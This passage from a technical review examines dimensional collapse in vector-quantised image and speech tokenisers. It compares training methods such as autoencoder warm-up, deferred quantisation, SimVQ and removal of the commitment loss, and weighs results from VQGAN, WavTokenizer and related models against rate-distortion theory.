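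Fang and colleagues fitted thirteen quantisers at the same rate of 8,192 bits per image, using 512 tokens with 65,536 possible values each. They fitted them to the latents from the frozen encoder of VAR, a pretrained image tokeniser. The encoder turns each image into a 16 by 16 grid of 32-dimensional vectors. Some of the quantisers were ordinary vector quantisers, and the others were product quantisers or scalar quantisers, which round each number separately.

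The lowest squared errors were 0.201 for vector, 0.209 for product and 0.231 for scalar quantisation. The team then retrained the decoder for each quantiser and measured rFID, which compares the statistics of reconstructed and original images in another network's features (lower is better). The best scores were 0.86, 0.93 and 1.07, in the same order.

In theory, the best errors must come in this order, because every scalar grid is also a product codebook, and every product codebook is also a list of vectors. Splitting can't improve on the best single codebook at the same rate. It can improve on a badly trained one, though, as Fang and colleagues' results show when one sets each vector quantiser beside the product quantiser trained by the same method:

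| Training method | Error, vector | Codewords used | Error, product | Codewords used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.422 | 0.2% | 0.233 | 59.2% |
| Online clustering | 0.280 | 13.5% | 0.211 | 100% |
| Moving average | 0.217 | 65.5% | 0.209 | 100% |
| Distribution matching, MMD | 0.201 | 99.9% | 0.212 | 100% |
| Distribution matching, Wasserstein | 0.201 | 99.6% | 0.217 | 100% |

Splitting reduced the error for the three methods that left many codewords unused in the single codebook. For the two that already used nearly all of them, it increased the error by 5% and 8%. Tokenisers usually use moving averages, so a practitioner could well see an improvement from splitting at equal rate. That improvement could come from using more of the codewords, with no change in how many dimensions are useful. A fair test of DCVQ would need a well-trained single codebook as its baseline.

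However, utilisation alone did not decide the outcome. Across the thirteen quantisers, rFID had a rank correlation of 0.996 with squared error but only −0.54 with utilisation. FSQ, a scalar method, used every possible value and still had an error of 0.272.

### Why low-dimensional latents suit a vector quantiser

Fang and colleagues also prove that vector quantisers can exploit low-dimensional latents in cases where product and scalar quantisers cannot. In their example, the d numbers in each latent are all equal to a single quantity, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The latents lie on a line that runs diagonally to the axes. A vector quantiser places its K codewords along the line and has an error of

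$$\frac{d}{3K^2}.$$

A scalar quantiser must round each of the d numbers separately. With only K combinations to share among them, it has about K^(1/d) levels for each number, and the error is

$$\frac{d}{3K^{2/d}}.$$

For two numbers that are always equal and 16 codewords, the error is 0.0026 with the vector quantiser and 0.042 with the scalar quantiser. The scalar quantiser has four levels on each axis, which give 16 combinations, but if both axes have the same levels, only the four combinations on the diagonal ever occur.

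The scalar quantiser's disadvantage in this example comes from the line's position. If the encoder rotated the latents so that the line lay along one axis, the quantiser could put all 16 levels on that axis and match the vector quantiser. A rotation would not help in the same way with a curve that bends through many dimensions. Fang and colleagues note that their upper bound for vector quantisers extends to sets of this kind.

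For latents that fill a subspace of dimension d_eff inside the cube from −1 to 1, the upper bound on the best vector quantiser's error is

$$\frac{4\,d\,d_{\mathrm{eff}}}{K^{2/d_{\mathrm{eff}}}}.$$

In this formula, d_eff is the exact dimension of the subspace, with no 99% threshold. The bound is loose. For latents of 32 numbers and a codebook of 65,536 codewords, it is informative only up to six dimensions, because from seven onwards it exceeds 32, the largest squared length a latent can have. The bound is useful for its exponent, which shows that extra codewords reduce the error faster when the subspace has fewer dimensions.

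This supports the view that low-dimensional codebooks are efficient, but only for latents that are already low-dimensional. It leaves open whether an encoder should produce such latents. The experiment cannot answer that question either, because it used VAR's encoder and kept it frozen. That encoder had been trained together with a quantiser, and any direction it lost during that training was missing for all thirteen quantisers.

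### Narrow and wide latents

Many designers now narrow the latent on purpose. *VP-VAE* (2026) projects each latent to a lower dimension, typically 16 or fewer, before quantisation and expands it afterwards. The paper claims that this keeps enough capacity for high-fidelity reconstruction. LlamaGen, an image generator, uses 8 dimensions per latent, while the original VQGAN used 256.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer*, object that lowering the latent dimension reduces model capacity. Their alternative, SimVQ, keeps the codewords high-dimensional and passes the whole codebook through one learned linear layer, so that each training step moves all the codewords together, including those with no latents assigned to them.

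*MGVQ* (2025) makes a similar objection and keeps 32 numbers per latent. It splits them into four groups of eight or eight groups of four, each with its own codebook, so each codebook is still about as narrow as those Zhang, Shen and colleagues observed. Training hides a random number of the last groups to discourage the codebooks from encoding the same content, which forces the earlier groups to carry the coarse structure of the image. The reconstructions are far better than LlamaGen's on the same grid, but each latent also has 52 or 88 bits, compared with LlamaGen's 14.

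*MGVQ* also lists results for LlamaGen on a finer grid, which allow a comparison at nearly equal rate. The last column gives PSNR, a logarithmic measure of squared pixel error in decibels, where higher is better.

| Tokeniser | Numbers per latent | Latents per image | Bits per image | rFID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | 8 | 256 | 3,584 | 2.19 | 20.79 |
| MGVQ, 4 groups | 32 | 256 | 13,312 | 0.64 | 23.71 |
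| LlamaGen | 8 | 1,024 | 14,336 | 0.59 | 24.45 |
| MGVQ, 8 groups | 32 | 256 | 22,528 | 0.49 | 24.70 |

LlamaGen uses 8% more bits than the four-group MGVQ and scores better on both measures, even though its latents have only 8 numbers. Most of MGVQ's advantage on the coarse grid could therefore come from its extra bits. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in training and size. MGVQ's network for the coarse grid has 210 million parameters, and Fang and colleagues list 68 million for LlamaGen's tokeniser. A coarse grid with many bits per latent also gives a language model fewer positions to predict, which may matter more to some users than pixel error.

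In *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026) varied the codeword length while keeping the rest of the system fixed. They trained VQ-VAEs on ImageNet with a 64 by 64 grid, 1,024 to 8,192 codewords, and codewords of 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 numbers. Larger codebooks consistently improved the reconstructions. Longer codewords generally made them worse, with the best results at 8 numbers and the worst at 128.

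Excess width reduced quality only slightly. With 8,192 codewords, PSNR fell from 35.3 to 35.1, or roughly 5% more squared error. Reconstruction quality dropped sharply when codewords had fewer than 8 numbers. Width only sets an upper limit on how many dimensions a codebook uses, and one with 128-number codewords may use very few. But the sharp drop below 8 suggests that the 8-number codebooks used most of their dimensions. If they had used only three or four, removing one or two of the others should have made little difference.

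Reyhanian and Wiskott's main purpose was to compare these models with two-level VQ-VAEs, which add a coarser 32 by 32 grid with its own codebook. They matched the two designs on codebook size times codeword length, which measures how many numbers the codebooks store. On that basis the two-level models were ahead by 0.4 or 0.5 decibels at 8 numbers per codeword. The number of bits per image is a different quantity, and on that basis the lead disappears:

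| Model, 8-number codewords | Codebook | Bits per image | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level | 2,048 | 45,056 | 34.5 |
| Two-level | 2 × 512 | 46,080 | 34.5 |
| Single-level | 4,096 | 49,152 | 35.0 |
| Two-level | 2 × 1,024 | 51,200 | 34.9 |
| Single-level | 8,192 | 53,248 | 35.3 |
| Two-level | 2 × 2,048 | 56,320 | 35.4 |

This strengthens their conclusion that accurate reconstruction doesn't require a hierarchy. As with product quantisation, splitting the code into parts has no clear benefit once the single codebook trains well and both use the same number of bits.

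### How large a spectral gap is normal

*Unveiling And Addressing Dimensional Collapse In Vector Quantization Models Via Codebook Regularization* compares the spectrum of the codewords with that of the continuous latents. The codebook has a much lower effective rank than the latents, even in models that use every codeword. The paper attributes this to vector quantisation suppressing low-variance components, and proposes a codebook penalty that restores them and encourages each dimension to carry unique information. It reports significant improvements in reconstruction and in the images that downstream models generate from the tokens. In the accompanying release, *DimVQ*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the penalty to SimVQ models with 65,536 and 262,144 128-dimensional codewords.

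Even an optimal quantiser leaves some gap between the two spectra. The covariance identity implies that its codewords vary less than the latents, and reverse water-filling removes a larger fraction of the variance from low-variance directions than from high-variance ones.

The predicted gap can be very large. A common definition of effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j\Big),\qquad p_j=\frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_i\lambda_i},$$

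which equals the number of directions when all variances are equal. Suppose the latents have 128 directions with variances 1/j. An ideal 16-bit code, the rate of a 65,536-entry codebook, would give the following figures:

| | Latents | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|
| Directions with any variance | 128 | 24 |
| Effective dimension (99% rule) | 122 | 19 |
| Effective rank | 47 | 10 |

The 16-bit code with the lowest possible squared error on these latents has an effective rank of 10, against 47 for the latents themselves, a gap that would look like severe collapse. With other spectra the gap can disappear. If the latents varied equally in four directions and not at all in any others, an ideal code would shrink all four by the same factor and its effective rank would also be 4. A gap in effective rank therefore can't be called excessive until someone has calculated the gap that the latents' own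 spectrum predicts.

One could make that calculation by fitting a new codebook of the same size to the frozen latents with k-means, then comparing its spectrum and error with those of the trained codebook. If the new codebook varied more in the weak directions and had lower error, the problem would be in the trained codebook. If the two matched, the trained codebook would be doing about as well as k-means can on those latents, and any remaining problem would be in the encoder.

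The same identity limits what a codebook penalty can achieve by itself. Let each codeword e_k start at the mean of its cell, and let the penalty move it by δ_k. If the assignments stay the same, the average squared error increases by

$$\sum_k p_k\,\|\delta_k\|^2 ,$$

where p_k is the share of latents in cell k. Reassigning each latent to its nearest codeword recovers some of this, but if the original codebook was optimal, the error cannot end up lower than before. For fixed latents, then, restoring variance to an optimal codebook increases the latent error or at best leaves it unchanged.

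If DimVQ improves reconstruction, either the codebooks were not already optimal or the penalty changes what the encoder and decoder learn. In the model of the previous section, the decoder has no gradient in an inactive direction. If the penalty makes the codewords vary in that direction, the nearest-neighbour rule tends to select codewords close to the latent there, which gives the decoder a weak signal it can start to learn from. A moderate penalty could therefore revive a lost direction. A strong one would push the variances towards equality, and 16 bits spread evenly over 128 directions of equal variance remove only 16% of the squared error.

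The best strength for rank regularisation depends on the number of bits, and DimVQ's codebooks are very large. This may also explain why DimVQ reports gains while rank regularisation could hurt the VQ-VAEs of Zhang, Shen and colleagues. Measuring rank and error while varying both penalty strength and codebook size would test this explanation.

### What the 99% threshold leaves out

Effective dimension excludes directions that together hold less than 1% of the variance, but some of them can still carry many bits. Suppose two latent directions hold 99.5% and 0.5% of the variance, and the codebook has 4,096 entries, or 12 bits. The ideal code gives 7.9 bits to the first direction and 4.1 bits to the second, enough to distinguish about 17 levels. The codewords have effective dimension 1, even though a third of the bits describe the second direction.

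The effect is probably smaller in WavTokenizer. If its four main directions shared 99% of the latent variance equally and a fifth held the remaining 1%, an ideal 12-bit code would give the fifth only about half a bit. If ten directions shared that 1% equally, none of them would receive any bits. How much the count misses depends on how the last 1% is distributed, which the full spectrum would show but the effective dimension alone does not.

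Effective dimension also depends on how the encoder scales each component. In the four-component example with variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, the effective dimension is 4. If the encoder doubles its weight on the first component and the decoder halves its own, the variance of that component rises to 64 and the effective dimension falls to 3, although an unquantised network would produce the same reconstructions. Two tokenisers can therefore differ in effective dimension merely because one encoder scales up a high-variance direction.

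Comparisons between papers are also uncertain because the measures give different counts, such as 24, 19 and 10 for the same ideal 16-bit code.

A more direct measure would keep the codewords' first m principal directions, replace the rest with their averages, and record how much the decoder's output deteriorates as m falls. *PCA-VAE* (2026) contains a similar experiment on unquantised latents. Its network learns 256 ordered directions, and its reconstructions approach or exceed those of SimVQ when only 5% to 10% of the directions (13 to 26) are kept. Each direction carries a continuous number, so the two methods are not compared at equal bits. The result does show that a tokeniser can do without most of 256 directions, though the number kept is still several times what the VQGAN codebooks use.

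### Sound economy or lost capacity

Narrow latents do not reduce capacity in bits, because the limit for K codewords is log₂ K bits wherever the codewords lie. Even if all 4,096 codewords lay on a line, a sufficiently flexible decoder could map each one to a different picture.

Using few dimensions restricts how the codewords can be arranged. The quantiser replaces each latent with a nearby codeword, and a smooth decoder turns neighbouring codewords into similar outputs, so the encoder has to place similar image patches close together. On a line, each codeword has only two immediate neighbours, but patches vary in brightness, colour, texture and the position of edges. An encoder limited to a line would have to put some similar patches far apart or some different ones close together. Each added dimension eases this constraint, until there are too few codewords to cover the space.

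For image tokenisers with 10 to 13 bits per latent, quality seems to peak near eight dimensions. In Reyhanian and Wiskott's sweep, quality dropped sharply below that width and declined slightly above it. Zhao and colleagues' results with delayed quantisation are consistent with this. At 1,024 codewords, raising the effective dimension from 7 to 19 barely changed the absolute pixel error, which was 0.141 and 0.143 respectively. The upper part of Zhang, Shen and colleagues' range of four to ten dimensions therefore looks like a sensible use of the bits, while the two or three dimensions in Zhao's VQGAN codebooks seem too few.

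That estimate is based on only a few image models. Reyhanian and Wiskott's latents each cover 4 by 4 pixels, while Zhao's cover 16 by 16. A larger patch can vary in more ways, so VQGAN should if anything need more dimensions at the same number of bits. This report has no comparable sweep of widths for speech, so WavTokenizer's four dimensions are harder to judge.

VQGAN's dimension count stayed at 2 while the codebook grew 64-fold, which is stronger evidence of a loss. An ideal code's count would stay at 2 only if the latent variances fell very steeply. A spectrum that steep might reflect the images themselves, but the previous section's model also predicts one when a quantiser interrupts learning. Fang and colleagues' frozen encoder can't separate these explanations, and neither can the comparison with MGVQ, because it changes the bits along with the width. An experiment could separate them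 by changing only when quantisation begins, while keeping the architecture, codebook size and total training time fixed.

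## Experiments that train without the quantiser first

Zhao and colleagues tested autoencoder warm-up on VQGAN and WavTokenizer. They trained each model without the quantiser for a set number of steps, usually placed the codewords by running k-means on the latents, and then switched the quantiser on for the rest of training. Łańcucki and colleagues had already delayed quantisation in 2020 to make training more stable. Zhao and colleagues also track the effective dimension, to test whether the timing of quantisation explains codebooks with only two or three dimensions.

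### VQGAN on 20,000 images

The largest set of runs trained VQGAN on 128 by 128 pixel images, with an 8 by 8 grid of latents of 256 numbers each. Zhao's team trained on 20,000 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and evaluated on another 5,000. They tried three codebook sizes and eight warm-up lengths, from zero to 40,000 steps. Every run lasted 100,000 steps in total, so a longer warm-up left fewer steps with the quantiser. The commitment weight was 0.25. These runs had no adversarial loss, because the standard VQGAN recipe adds one only after 250,000 steps.

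Two baselines had no warm-up. Basic VQGAN starts its codewords at random values near zero and moves them by gradient descent. The stronger baseline places its codewords with k-means, updates them with moving averages and moves dead codewords to current latents ("respawning" in the table). All the warm-up runs manage their codebooks the same way as the stronger baseline, so it is the fair comparison.

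Each cell below gives the codebook's effective dimension, then L1, then rFID. L1 is the average absolute difference between original and reconstructed pixels. Lower is better for both L1 and rFID.

| Warm-up steps | 1,024 codewords | 16,384 codewords | 65,536 codewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, basic | 2 / 0.153 / 87.8 | 2 / 0.153 / 81.0 | 2 / 0.153 / 83.6 |
| 0, respawning | 3 / 0.148 / 74.2 | 3 / 0.140 / 69.7 | 5 / 0.140 / 67.9 |
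| 1,000 | 5 / 0.142 / 69.1 | 4 / 0.134 / 61.9 | 5 / 0.128 / 52.6 |
| 5,000 | 7 / 0.141 / 61.7 | 7 / 0.129 / 51.4 | 7 / 0.124 / 47.4 |
| 10,000 | 7 / 0.141 / 63.4 | 10 / 0.128 / 52.0 | 12 / 0.124 / 47.8 |
| 15,000 | 10 / 0.142 / 67.0 | 12 / 0.129 / 51.4 | 13 / 0.124 / 47.3 |
| 20,000 | 11 / 0.142 / 60.9 | 13 / 0.129 / 52.6 | 14 / 0.125 / 47.4 |
| 30,000 | 14 / 0.142 / 61.8 | 15 / 0.130 / 49.8 | 16 / 0.126 / 46.7 |
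| 40,000 | 19 / 0.143 / 61.3 | 17 / 0.131 / 50.6 | 18 / 0.126 / 43.9 |

Warm-up raised the dimension at every codebook size and increased the benefit of enlarging the codebook. In the respawning baseline, using 64 times as many codewords reduced L1 by 6% and rFID by 9%. After a warm-up of 20,000 steps, the same increase reduced them by 12% and 22%.

Only part of the gain comes from extra dimensions. With 65,536 codewords, a warm-up of only 1,000 steps left the effective dimension at 5 but gave about three quarters of the best improvement in L1. It also raised codebook utilisation from 47% to 98%, which allows about one more bit per latent. The runs with 16,384 codewords give a cleaner comparison because the baseline already used 99.9% of its codewords. In those runs, a 1,000-step warm-up added one dimension and gave about half of the best improvement in L1.

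### Where quality stops following dimension

L1 was lowest after 10,000 steps of warm-up for the two smaller codebooks and after 5,000 for the largest, when the effective dimensions were 7, 10 and 7. Longer warm-ups raised the effective dimension to between 17 and 19, but L1 became slightly worse.

Rate-distortion theory predicts most of this flattening. In the 64-direction Gaussian example with variances 1/j and 10 bits, a code restricted to three directions has an error of 2.93, while the ideal code has an error of 2.35. Using five directions instead of three closes 60% of that gap, and using seven closes 85%. The other nine directions in the ideal code reduce the error only slightly, because few bits are left to describe them.

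The theory does not predict that L1 will get worse, since an ideal quantiser can always ignore a direction that isn't useful. L1 may have worsened because the codebook and decoder had only 60,000 quantised training steps to adapt to each other after a 40,000-step warm-up, compared with 90,000 after a 10,000-step warm-up. Runs with an equal number of quantised steps would show whether the extra dimensions themselves make L1 worse.

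LPIPS, which measures the difference between each image and its reconstruction in the features of a trained network, kept improving for longer. With 16,384 codewords, it fell from 0.372 without warm-up to 0.302 after 10,000 steps and 0.294 after 40,000. Small differences in rFID are less informative, because with 1,024 codewords rFID went from 61.7 to 63.4, 67.0 and 60.9 at successive warm-up lengths, and Zhao and colleagues trained each of these models with only one random seed.

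### The full ImageNet collection

Training on 20,000 images for 100,000 steps uses each image about 320 times. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels and with 16,384 codewords. These runs lasted 500,000 steps, or about six passes through the data, with the adversarial loss switched on halfway through.

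| Warm-up steps | Codewords used | Effective dimension | L1 | LPIPS | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, basic | 8.1% | 4 | 0.143 | 0.304 | 7.91 |
| 0, respawning | 100% | 5 | 0.136 | 0.284 | 7.07 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 5 | 0.131 | 0.280 | 7.22 |
| 6,000 | 100% | 11 | 0.136 | 0.268 | 5.97 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 13 | 0.127 | 0.260 | 5.88 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 16 | 0.131 | 0.260 | 5.35 |
| 30,000 | 100% | 18 | 0.129 | 0.260 | 5.37 |

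The warm-up results are the best evidence that the lost dimensions matter. The respawning baseline already used every codeword, so warm-up could not help by reviving dead ones. Even the longest warm-up took only 6% of the training steps, so losing those steps of quantised training hardly matters. A warm-up of 1,000 steps left the dimension at 5 and did not improve rFID. A warm-up of 6,000 steps more than doubled the dimension and lowered rFID to 5.97. The best rFID was 5.35, which is 24% below the respawning baseline's.

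L1 changes less regularly with warm-up length. It rises or falls by up to 0.009 between neighbouring lengths, as much as the difference between the respawning baseline and the best run. The evidence for better pixel accuracy on ImageNet-1K is therefore weaker than the evidence for better rFID and LPIPS.

### Speech

A WavTokenizer run takes about seven days on two H200 GPUs, so Zhao's team trained each audio model only once, with the same random seed and a single warm-up length. Each model trained for 100 epochs on LibriTTS, a collection of read English speech. The warm-up runs had no quantiser for the first 43 epochs, because the dimension of the latents had levelled off by then.

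The comparison uses five measures of sound quality. Mel is the difference between the spectrograms of the original and the reconstruction, with frequency bands that follow human pitch perception. PESQ is a standard estimate of perceived speech quality, STOI estimates intelligibility, and UTMOS is a network's prediction of how listeners would rate the speech. Voicing F1 measures whether the vocal cords vibrate at the same times in the original and the reconstruction. Lower is better for Mel, and higher is better for the others. The results below are for the cleaner of two test sets.

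| Codewords | Warm-up | Used | Dimension | Mel | PESQ | STOI | UTMOS | Voicing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | no | 100% | 4 | 0.480 | 2.336 | 0.912 | 4.051 | 0.940 |
| 4,096 | yes | 100% | 11 | 0.469 | 2.275 | 0.907 | 3.980 | 0.931 |
| 8,192 | no | 16.9% | 4 | 0.510 | 2.179 | 0.902 | 4.009 | 0.934 |
| 8,192 | yes | 100% | 17 | 0.448 | 2.425 | 0.915 | 3.991 | 0.933 |
| 16,384 | no | 8.4% | 4 | 0.497 | 2.209 | 0.904 | 4.007 | 0.936 |
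| 16,384 | yes | 100% | 19 | 0.432 | 2.514 | 0.920 | 4.041 | 0.942 |
| 65,536 | yes | 99.7% | 21 | 0.428 | 2.626 | 0.925 | 4.050 | 0.940 |

At 4,096 codewords, the size WavTokenizer normally uses, warm-up nearly tripled the dimension but made four of the five scores worse, improving only the mel difference. Zhao and colleagues consider the extra dimensions surplus at this size because four are enough for the codebook to fill. Twelve bits allow eight levels along each of four axes but only about two along each of eleven. The shorter quantised phase, 57 epochs instead of 100, could also explain the slightly lower scores, and one run per setting is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

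At 8,192 and 16,384 codewords, warm-up raised PESQ by 11% and 14%. But the baselines had lost most of their codewords as well as most of their dimensions. Both used about 1,380 codewords, which can carry at most 10.4 bits per vector, fewer than the 4,096-codeword model. The warm-up models could use 13 and 14 bits, so part of their advantage must come from the extra bits.

The baselines may also be weaker than necessary. Ji and colleagues kept 68% and 27% of the codewords in use at these two sizes. Zhao's team lowered the threshold for declaring a codeword dead as the codebook grew in the warm-up runs, but kept the default of 1.0 in the baselines. A batch contains 9,000 latents per GPU, so each of 16,384 codewords receives on average about 0.55 latents from one GPU, or 1.1 from both. At that codebook size, the default threshold can mark codewords as dead even when the model uses them all evenly.

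With warm-up, the audio models improved on mel, PESQ and STOI at every increase in codebook size. UTMOS and voicing F1 barely changed, and the 65,536-codeword model with warm-up did no better on either than the 4,096-codeword model without it. The audio results support using warm-up to train large codebooks, but they are weak evidence that extra dimensions improve speech when the number of usable bits stays the same.

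### Testing the upper bound on dimension

The warm-up theorem limits how many directions can survive, given the spectrum of the latents when the quantiser is switched on. It assumes a linear network and Gaussian data, so Zhao's team checked whether the limit also holds for VQGAN. For each of the eight warm-up lengths in the ImageNet-100 experiment, they computed the variances of the autoencoder's latents over all 20,000 training images. They applied reverse water-filling at 10, 14 and 16 bits, counted the active directions, and compared the count with the effective dimension of the codebook at the end of training. The count was higher in all 24 settings, so the limit held in each of them.

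The bound is loose. Zhao and colleagues describe the gap as roughly the same at every warm-up length and slightly smaller for larger codebooks, so the bound predicts changes in dimension better than the dimension itself. They suggest the gap arises mainly because a real codebook is less efficient than Shannon's channel. Some of it must come from comparing the number of active directions with the effective dimension, since these differ even for an ideal code (with variances of 1/j and 14 bits, there are 21 active directions but the effective dimension is 17). The inefficiency of real codebooks may matter less, since the best codebooks for Brownian motion use at most one fewer direction than the ideal channel.

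An upper bound is weaker evidence than a prediction because it is easier to satisfy. Even 256, the length of a VQGAN latent, would have been above the trained dimension in all 24 settings. The bound and the trained dimension both rose with warm-up length and codebook size. This is more informative, but many explanations of collapse would predict the same trend, since the codebook will probably use more directions if the encoder's output varies in more of them. The settings are also not independent, because the three codebook sizes share the same eight latent spectra.

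The test could still have failed, because with a commitment weight of 0.25 the solvable model does not guarantee that a lost direction stays lost, and a non-linear network might learn new directions after the switch. If that had happened on a large scale, some codebooks would have ended above the bound. A sharper test would compute the effective dimension of the ideal code's output from the same spectra and compare it with that of the trained codebook.

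Zhao and colleagues recommend ending the warm-up when the autoencoder's effective dimension levels off, which took 20,000 to 40,000 steps on ImageNet. This is meant to ensure that dimension is not the limiting factor. It does not minimise L1, which was lowest after 5,000 or 10,000 steps in the ImageNet-100 runs.

### Training without the commitment loss

In the solvable model, lost directions stay frozen because the commitment loss cancels the gradient that would restore them. If the weight on that loss, β, is zero, the directions should eventually return. Zhao's team tested this by removing the commitment loss from both VQGAN baselines on the 20,000 images.

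For basic VQGAN, the effective dimension of the codebook rose from 2 to 248, 253 and 254 at the three codebook sizes. The increase came from unused codewords, which had stayed at their random starting positions, spread over all 256 dimensions. The models used 3.7% of the codewords at the smallest size, 0.3% at the middle size and almost none at the largest. The reconstructions were far worse, with rFID as high as 368.

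Random points would give the same counts. In 256 dimensions, 1,024 random points have an effective dimension of about 248, 16,384 points about 253, and 65,536 points about 254. The codewords start within 1/K of zero in every coordinate, so if even a few dozen had moved away to follow the latents, they would have dominated the variance and lowered the count. The few codewords in use had therefore probably not moved far either, so these runs provide no evidence on whether lost directions recover.

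The respawning baseline is a better test, because it kept more than 98% of its codewords in use without the commitment loss:

| Codewords | β | Effective dimension | L1 | LPIPS | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.148 | 0.389 | 74.2 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 22 | 0.157 | 0.372 | 78.0 |
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.140 | 0.372 | 69.7 |
| 16,384 | 0 | 5 | 0.136 | 0.338 | 61.3 |
| 65,536 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.140 | 0.363 | 67.9 |
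| 65,536 | 0 | 5 | 0.130 | 0.322 | 54.5 |

At 1,024 codewords, the dimension recovered as predicted, but L1 and rFID were worse with 22 dimensions than with three. The larger codebooks improved on every measure with almost no gain in dimension. Longer warm-ups gave better results than removing the commitment loss at every size, though at the two larger sizes removing it helped about as much as a 1,000-step warm-up.

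These results are evidence that the solvable model does not fully explain VQGAN. Zhao and colleagues blame slowly adapting codewords, which is plausible but does not explain why only the smallest codebook recovered. In an earlier version of their paper, they also blamed weight decay, which shrinks unused weights, but the VQGAN runs did not use it.

### Codewords that start in the wrong place

Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2024) propose delayed quantisation for a different reason in *Representation Collapsing Problems in Vector Quantization*. They blame the way the codebook is initialised. Many systems place the first codewords by running k-means on the outputs of an untrained encoder, and codewords that start bunched together may never spread out. In the paper's test on synthetic data with ten clusters, an untrained encoder squeezed its outputs into a narrow range with about five visible peaks,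 while a trained encoder separated all ten clusters.

In a second paper on the problem, *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) call the remedy deferred quantisation. As in autoencoder warm-up, they train without the quantiser and then use the trained encoder to place the codewords. They measured perplexity, which is the effective number of codewords in use, and the average distance between codewords. On ImageNet-100, deferral raised the perplexity of one tokeniser from 925 to 5,312 out of 16,384 and lowered its rFID from 12.2 to 8.6. Reconstruction improved less for a second tokeniser, from the image generator VAR, but the FID of images generated from its tokens fell from 12.9 to 10.4.

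Neither of these measures counts dimensions. Both explanations predict that warm-up will help, because it changes the encoder and the starting codewords together. Some VQGAN results help to separate the explanations. Basic VQGAN does not take its first codewords from the encoder, and its codebook still collapsed to two dimensions, so collapse does not require starting from an untrained encoder's outputs. However, basic VQGAN's codewords also start bunched together, near zero.

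Both the encoder and the codebook lose variation in ordinary quantised training. Zhao and colleagues found only two to four effective dimensions in the latents themselves when VQGAN and WavTokenizer trained with a quantiser, but many more when the same encoders trained without one. Badly placed codewords therefore cannot be the whole problem, because the latents would then still contain the variation that the codebook failed to cover. Bunched codewords could still have started the process, since the commitment loss pulls latents towards them.

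The 65,536-codeword audio model provides another hint. Its codewords started at random positions after the warm-up because k-means was too slow at that size, yet the codebook still reached 21 dimensions. However, respawning probably moved many of those codewords onto the trained encoder's latents, so they may have ended up well placed despite the random start.

The 2024 paper also attributes the loss of variation to encoders with too little capacity. In its synthetic test, the clusters merged in the latent space when the hidden layer was reduced from 32 units to 4. Low capacity can cause such a loss, but it cannot explain the VQGAN results, because the network was the same size in every run while its codebook dimension ranged from 2 to 19.

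### Codewords that fall behind

Other explanations concern codewords that lose all their latents. Each training step changes the encoder, which shifts the latents of every input, but only codewords with latents in the current batch move. The others stay where they are and may never again be the nearest codeword to any latent. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, call this encoder drift the fundamental cause of codebook collapse, by which they mean unused codewords.

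Two experiments in a follow-up paper, *NSVQ* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), support the mechanism. In the first, the team trained an ordinary autoencoder until it converged, placed the codewords with k-means and then switched on the quantiser. Utilisation still fell, so a trained encoder and good starting positions are not enough to keep codewords in use. In the second, the team multiplied the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10. Encoders with higher learning rates drifted more, and utilisation and rFID deteriorated badly. When the team also moved nearby unused codewords towards each latent and replaced dead ones, the encoder drifted just as much, but utilisation and rFID stayed nearly stable.

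Drift explains unused codewords well, but on its own it does not explain lost dimensions. On ImageNet-1K, the respawning baseline used all 16,384 codewords but had an effective dimension of only 5. A trained encoder does not protect the codewords by itself, as the falling utilisation in *NSVQ* shows. Zhao's team used respawning in every warm-up run, so their results cannot show what warm-up would do alone.

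SimVQ addresses the separate updating of codewords directly, since its learned linear layer moves the whole codebook at every step. Zhao, Zou and colleagues compared it with deferred quantisation on the VAR tokeniser:

| Training | Perplexity | Distance between codewords | Squared error | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,802 | 1.19 | 2.60 | 5.39 |
| SimVQ | 6,920 | 0.80 | 2.50 | 5.52 |
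| Deferred | 7,045 | 7.56 | 2.22 | 5.04 |
| Deferred and SimVQ | 8,223 | 0.93 | 2.17 | 4.93 |

SimVQ and deferral gave almost the same perplexity, so their codes have nearly the same entropy, about 12.8 bits. Yet SimVQ reduced the squared error by 4%, while deferral reduced it by 15%. Using more codewords more evenly therefore explains little of deferral's improvement. Codeword distance may also be a poor measure of collapse. In the table, the best tokeniser had a smaller average distance than the standard one, probably because distance depends on the scale of the latents, which the decoder can undo.

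Results in *Beyond Stationarity* suggest that, once all the codewords are in use, extra dimensions help more when the codebook is large. Lu and colleagues trained tokenisers on photographs of faces with codewords of either 3 or 64 numbers. Their two methods for countering drift kept every codeword in use at either size. With 64 or 1,024 codewords, using 3 numbers instead of 64 raised rFID by only 1% to 5%. With 8,912 codewords, it raised rFID by 21% for one method and 27% for the other. This broadly matches rate-distortion theory, which would suggest that a larger codebook can make use of more dimensions.

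Training an encoder from scratch with the quantiser on, and refitting the codebook with k-means every few steps, could rule out most of the rival explanations. The refits would keep the codewords well placed throughout training, so they could neither lag behind the encoder's outputs nor depend on where they started. If the latents still collapsed to a few dimensions, the likely cause would be the order in which the encoder learns its directions. With 1,024 codewords, this should be computationally feasible.

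### How long to wait

A longer delay is not always better. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, Zhao, Zou and colleagues found that training without the quantiser first gave slightly worse reconstructions with small codebooks. It became better at about 4,096 codewords, and the advantage grew with codebook size. They suspect that an encoder trained on continuous latents has to adjust when the quantiser is added. Zhao and colleagues report such an adjustment in the audio models, where PESQ dropped sharply at the switch and took roughly ten epochs to recover.

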